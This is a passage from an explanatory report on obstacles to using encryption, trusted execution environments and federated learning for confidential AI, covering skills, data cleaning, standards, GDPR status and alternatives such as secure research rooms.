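High computing overhead is a good explanation for why encrypted language models are rare. It explains much less about the limited use of TEEs, which usually reduce a GPU's output by between a few percent and half. If overhead were the main obstacle, TEE services should have more than 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic.

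### Scarce skills and unfinished tools

Part of Argonne's slowdown probably came from inexperience with a difficult method. Each encrypted image took up 245 megabytes, or about 310 kilobytes for each of its 784 pixels. That is roughly the size of one ciphertext at the settings the team used, and each ciphertext had room for 4,096 values. The team therefore seems to have encrypted every pixel separately, leaving 4,095 places in each ciphertext empty.

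CryptoNets, the 2016 system for handwritten digits, filled those places with the same pixel from thousands of different images. Martindale and colleagues report that it took 250 seconds per run and made about 59,000 predictions an hour, which is about 4,100 images per run. Argonne's method took 295 seconds to classify one image. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ. Packing images this way would not have made a single prediction faster, but a factory with 4,000 images to check could have had nearly all of them classified in about the time Argonne's method needed for one.

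Experts have trouble with the tools as well. Huang and colleagues, who specialise in this field, had to use one encryption library for image networks and another for transformers, because neither could run both. A laboratory that uses both kinds of model would have to learn and maintain two systems.

The ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), a guide for organisations that hold large amounts of personal data, warns that people without enough expertise may manage keys badly or choose the wrong settings, leaving no one protected. It recommends that they use ready-made products. For MPC, it also suggests handing the whole computation to a trusted provider, or running one server in-house while an outside provider runs the other.

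Handing everything over to specialists solves the staffing problem but brings back a party that everyone has to trust. Specialists also make mistakes, as the breaches at Phala and NEAR AI showed, though a university group with one part-time programmer would be unlikely to do better.

For anyone considering a TEE, staff time is probably a bigger barrier than the price of computing. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, the steps done by people took nearly all the time, and Google later found that making Gemini's code fully checkable was too much work. Most research groups have less money and expertise than these projects had.

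### Cleaning data that nobody may see

Researchers normally start by looking at their data, because real measurements contain typing errors, duplicates and gaps, but secure computation is designed to stop them from seeing it. The ICO names three tasks that are especially difficult under MPC: filling in missing values, removing duplicates and matching records that are similar but not identical.

In an example from the ICO's guide, three organisations that spent £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000 want to know their average spending, which is £15,000. Suppose somebody at the second organisation types £51,000 by mistake. The average becomes £27,000, and neither of the others can find the error because each sees only random-looking shares. The software could reject inputs above an agreed limit, but a limit of £100,000 would let this one through. A lower limit might exclude an organisation that really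 had spent a lot.

Laboratories also have trouble matching records. If one has recorded a compound as "iron(III) oxide" and the other as "Fe2O3", comparing hashes will miss the match. They would have to agree on names beforehand and clean their own lists separately, as the MELLODDY companies did with their units. This works for errors that can be recognised from one list alone, but it misses differences that show up only when the lists are side by side.

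Programmers can look for bugs by testing the software on *synthetic data*, invented records with the same general patterns as the real ones. But the ICO cautions that synthetic data may leave out unusual values, and these are often what makes a program fail. A program tested only on typical samples may then crash on an unusual one, inside a machine where the programmer isn't allowed to look.

### Hardware supply and standards

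There is less evidence that a shortage of confidential hardware is slowing adoption. Cloud companies do not offer every protected machine in every region, and the selection changes. This is inconvenient, particularly for a hospital that must keep its data in one country, but it is not a general shortage. Customers of Hopper GPUs may also have to rent a whole group of linked GPUs when they need only some of them.

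A lack of standards is a common complaint, but the ICO was able to list several in 2023:

| Method | Standards and guides listed by the ICO |
|---|---|
| MPC | IEEE 2842-2021, ITU-T X.1770 |
| Homomorphic encryption | a community standard, ISO/IEC 18033-6:2019, and a part on fully homomorphic encryption in development |
| TEEs | IEEE 2830-2021, IEEE 2952-2023, NISTIR 8320 |
| Federated learning | IEEE 3652.1-2020 |
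| Zero-knowledge proofs | a community reference, ISO/IEC 9798-5:2009 |
| Differential privacy | none |

The gap is serious for differential privacy because the whole protection depends on one setting, ε. The ICO found no agreement on how to balance privacy against usefulness. A company deciding whether to trust the Oak Ridge model, which had an ε of 9.35, could not have looked up whether that value was acceptable.

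For the other methods, a standard can describe how a system should work, but buyers need an inspection of the particular service, including the parts outside the protected hardware, to know whether it works that way. Such inspections are still rare.

NIST has begun to offer more practical help. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft open for comment until 13 July, gives instructions for running an encrypted AI model on sample health data. The prototype uses a virtual machine with Intel's TDX on Microsoft's cloud. As with confidential GPUs, the virtual machine receives the key to the model only if its attestation is acceptable. Intel's online service checks the attestation, and a program called a key broker compares the result with the model owner's rules. A separate key-management system then applies its own rules, so a mistake in one set of rules won't necessarily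 release the key.

An administrator who isn't a cryptographer could follow these instructions, so the draft is useful where skills are short. It is a limited model for a real service, though, because Intel makes the chip, the checking service and the key broker, and employs one of the three authors. A customer who copies the design has to trust Intel at nearly every step, although other products could do the job, according to the draft. The prototype also runs on an ordinary processor, while large models need confidential GPUs.

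To keep the demonstration simple, Bartock and colleagues store passwords in an unencrypted file and switch off a check on the key broker's identity. They warn that storing passwords this way is bad practice, but someone in a hurry may copy the commands anyway. Phala's breach showed the danger of letting a test setting reach a working service.

The key-release rules can require up-to-date firmware. This is sensible, but it would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack, which extracted signing keys from fully updated machines.

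### Whether encrypted data are still personal data

Hospitals and others that hold data about people must also consider whether encrypted records legally count as personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart apply to personal data. If encrypted records did not count, a hospital could send them to a cloud company with far fewer formalities.

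The EU's highest court ruled on coded data in EDPS v SRB on 4 September 2025. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the judgment suggests that some coded data may fall outside the GDPR for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people concerned. Many lawyers had assumed that coded records were personal data for everyone as long as anybody held the key. In July 2026, the EU's data protection regulators followed the court's approach in draft guidelines. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

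If a hospital sends records under homomorphic encryption and keeps the key, the records remain personal data for the hospital. The server's owner has a good argument that they are anonymous to it, especially if it has no prospect of getting the key. The hospital must still tell patients who will receive their data. Baker Botts, another law firm, expects regulators to examine who keeps the keys, how the parties separate their data and what their contracts forbid.

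The legal status of records is less clear in a TEE, which decrypts them inside the cloud company's building. If the test is what the company can realistically do, it matters that a $1,000 circuit board can read protected memory. A newly published attack could then change the records' legal status even if nobody had touched them.

Model updates in federated learning raise a similar problem because they can reveal information about the training data, as the ICO warns and MELLODDY's own test attack showed. If MELLODDY's records had described patients instead of molecules, a server that could read each update would probably have been handling personal data. Secure aggregation would have strengthened the argument that the server was not handling such data.

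The rules are also still changing, so a cautious hospital lawyer could reasonably advise waiting. The regulators' consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). A week before it closed, EU governments settled their position on a reform of the GDPR. They want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for coded data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In the UK, the ICO published draft guidance for researchers in August. According to Leiu's summary in *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (2026), secure research environments and federated access reduce the risks but do not automatically make data anonymous.

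This uncertainty cannot explain slow adoption everywhere. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not apply to the secrets in most of the cases described so far, such as alloys, drug molecules and proofs.

For personal data, weak incentives may slow adoption as much as unclear rules. The ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?* says that the law does not oblige organisations to adopt the newest methods. They should weigh cost when choosing a method, but cost does not excuse having no protection. A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that, under the draft for researchers, organisations *must* take appropriate security measures but *could* use privacy-enhancing technologies. Most of these technologies still involve personal data, so a hospital that pays for one must also do most of the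 usual legal work. The OECD suggests that governments help with guidance, research funding and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which organisations try out a technology under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox could help a hospital more than another general guide, because the hospital would get an answer about its own system.

### Contracts, secure rooms and local models

Many organisations may be right not to adopt these protections. If an open model is good enough, a laboratory can run it on its own computer without showing its data to anyone. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs less than a few weeks of a specialist's salary in many countries. A laboratory cannot run the best model itself when that model is secret, as Oak Ridge intended its classifier to be.

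If the parties can agree on someone to look after the secret data, a *trusted research environment* may be enough. Researchers work on the data inside a secure system and cannot take a copy away. UK organisations often run such systems on the Five Safes, a framework that covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Approved staff can see the records, so they can remove duplicates, correct the £51,000 and find out why a program crashed. They can also check results before release, which a server working on encrypted data cannot do. But a dishonest administrator could copy everything, including any secret model a visitor brought in.

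Contracts remain necessary even with strong encryption. The ICO describes a group of banks and law enforcement agencies that use homomorphic encryption to ask one another about suspected criminals. A bank can ask whether a customer has fraud flags elsewhere without revealing the customer's name, and a central hub combines the encrypted replies so that the bank does not learn who supplied them. The members still need a contract that sets out which questions they may ask, who may ask them and how to correct mistakes. (Duality Technologies, which sells such encryption, helped the ICO write the example.)

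The two laboratories from the opening example could first ask whether there is a third party they both trust. If there is, a contract and a secure room would probably be cheaper for a single project. A TEE becomes more attractive if they expect to exchange thousands of predictions over several years, because they can spread the setup work over all those predictions. It is also the better choice if neither laboratory will let an outsider's staff see its secrets. The ten MELLODDY companies were in roughly that position with their molecules.
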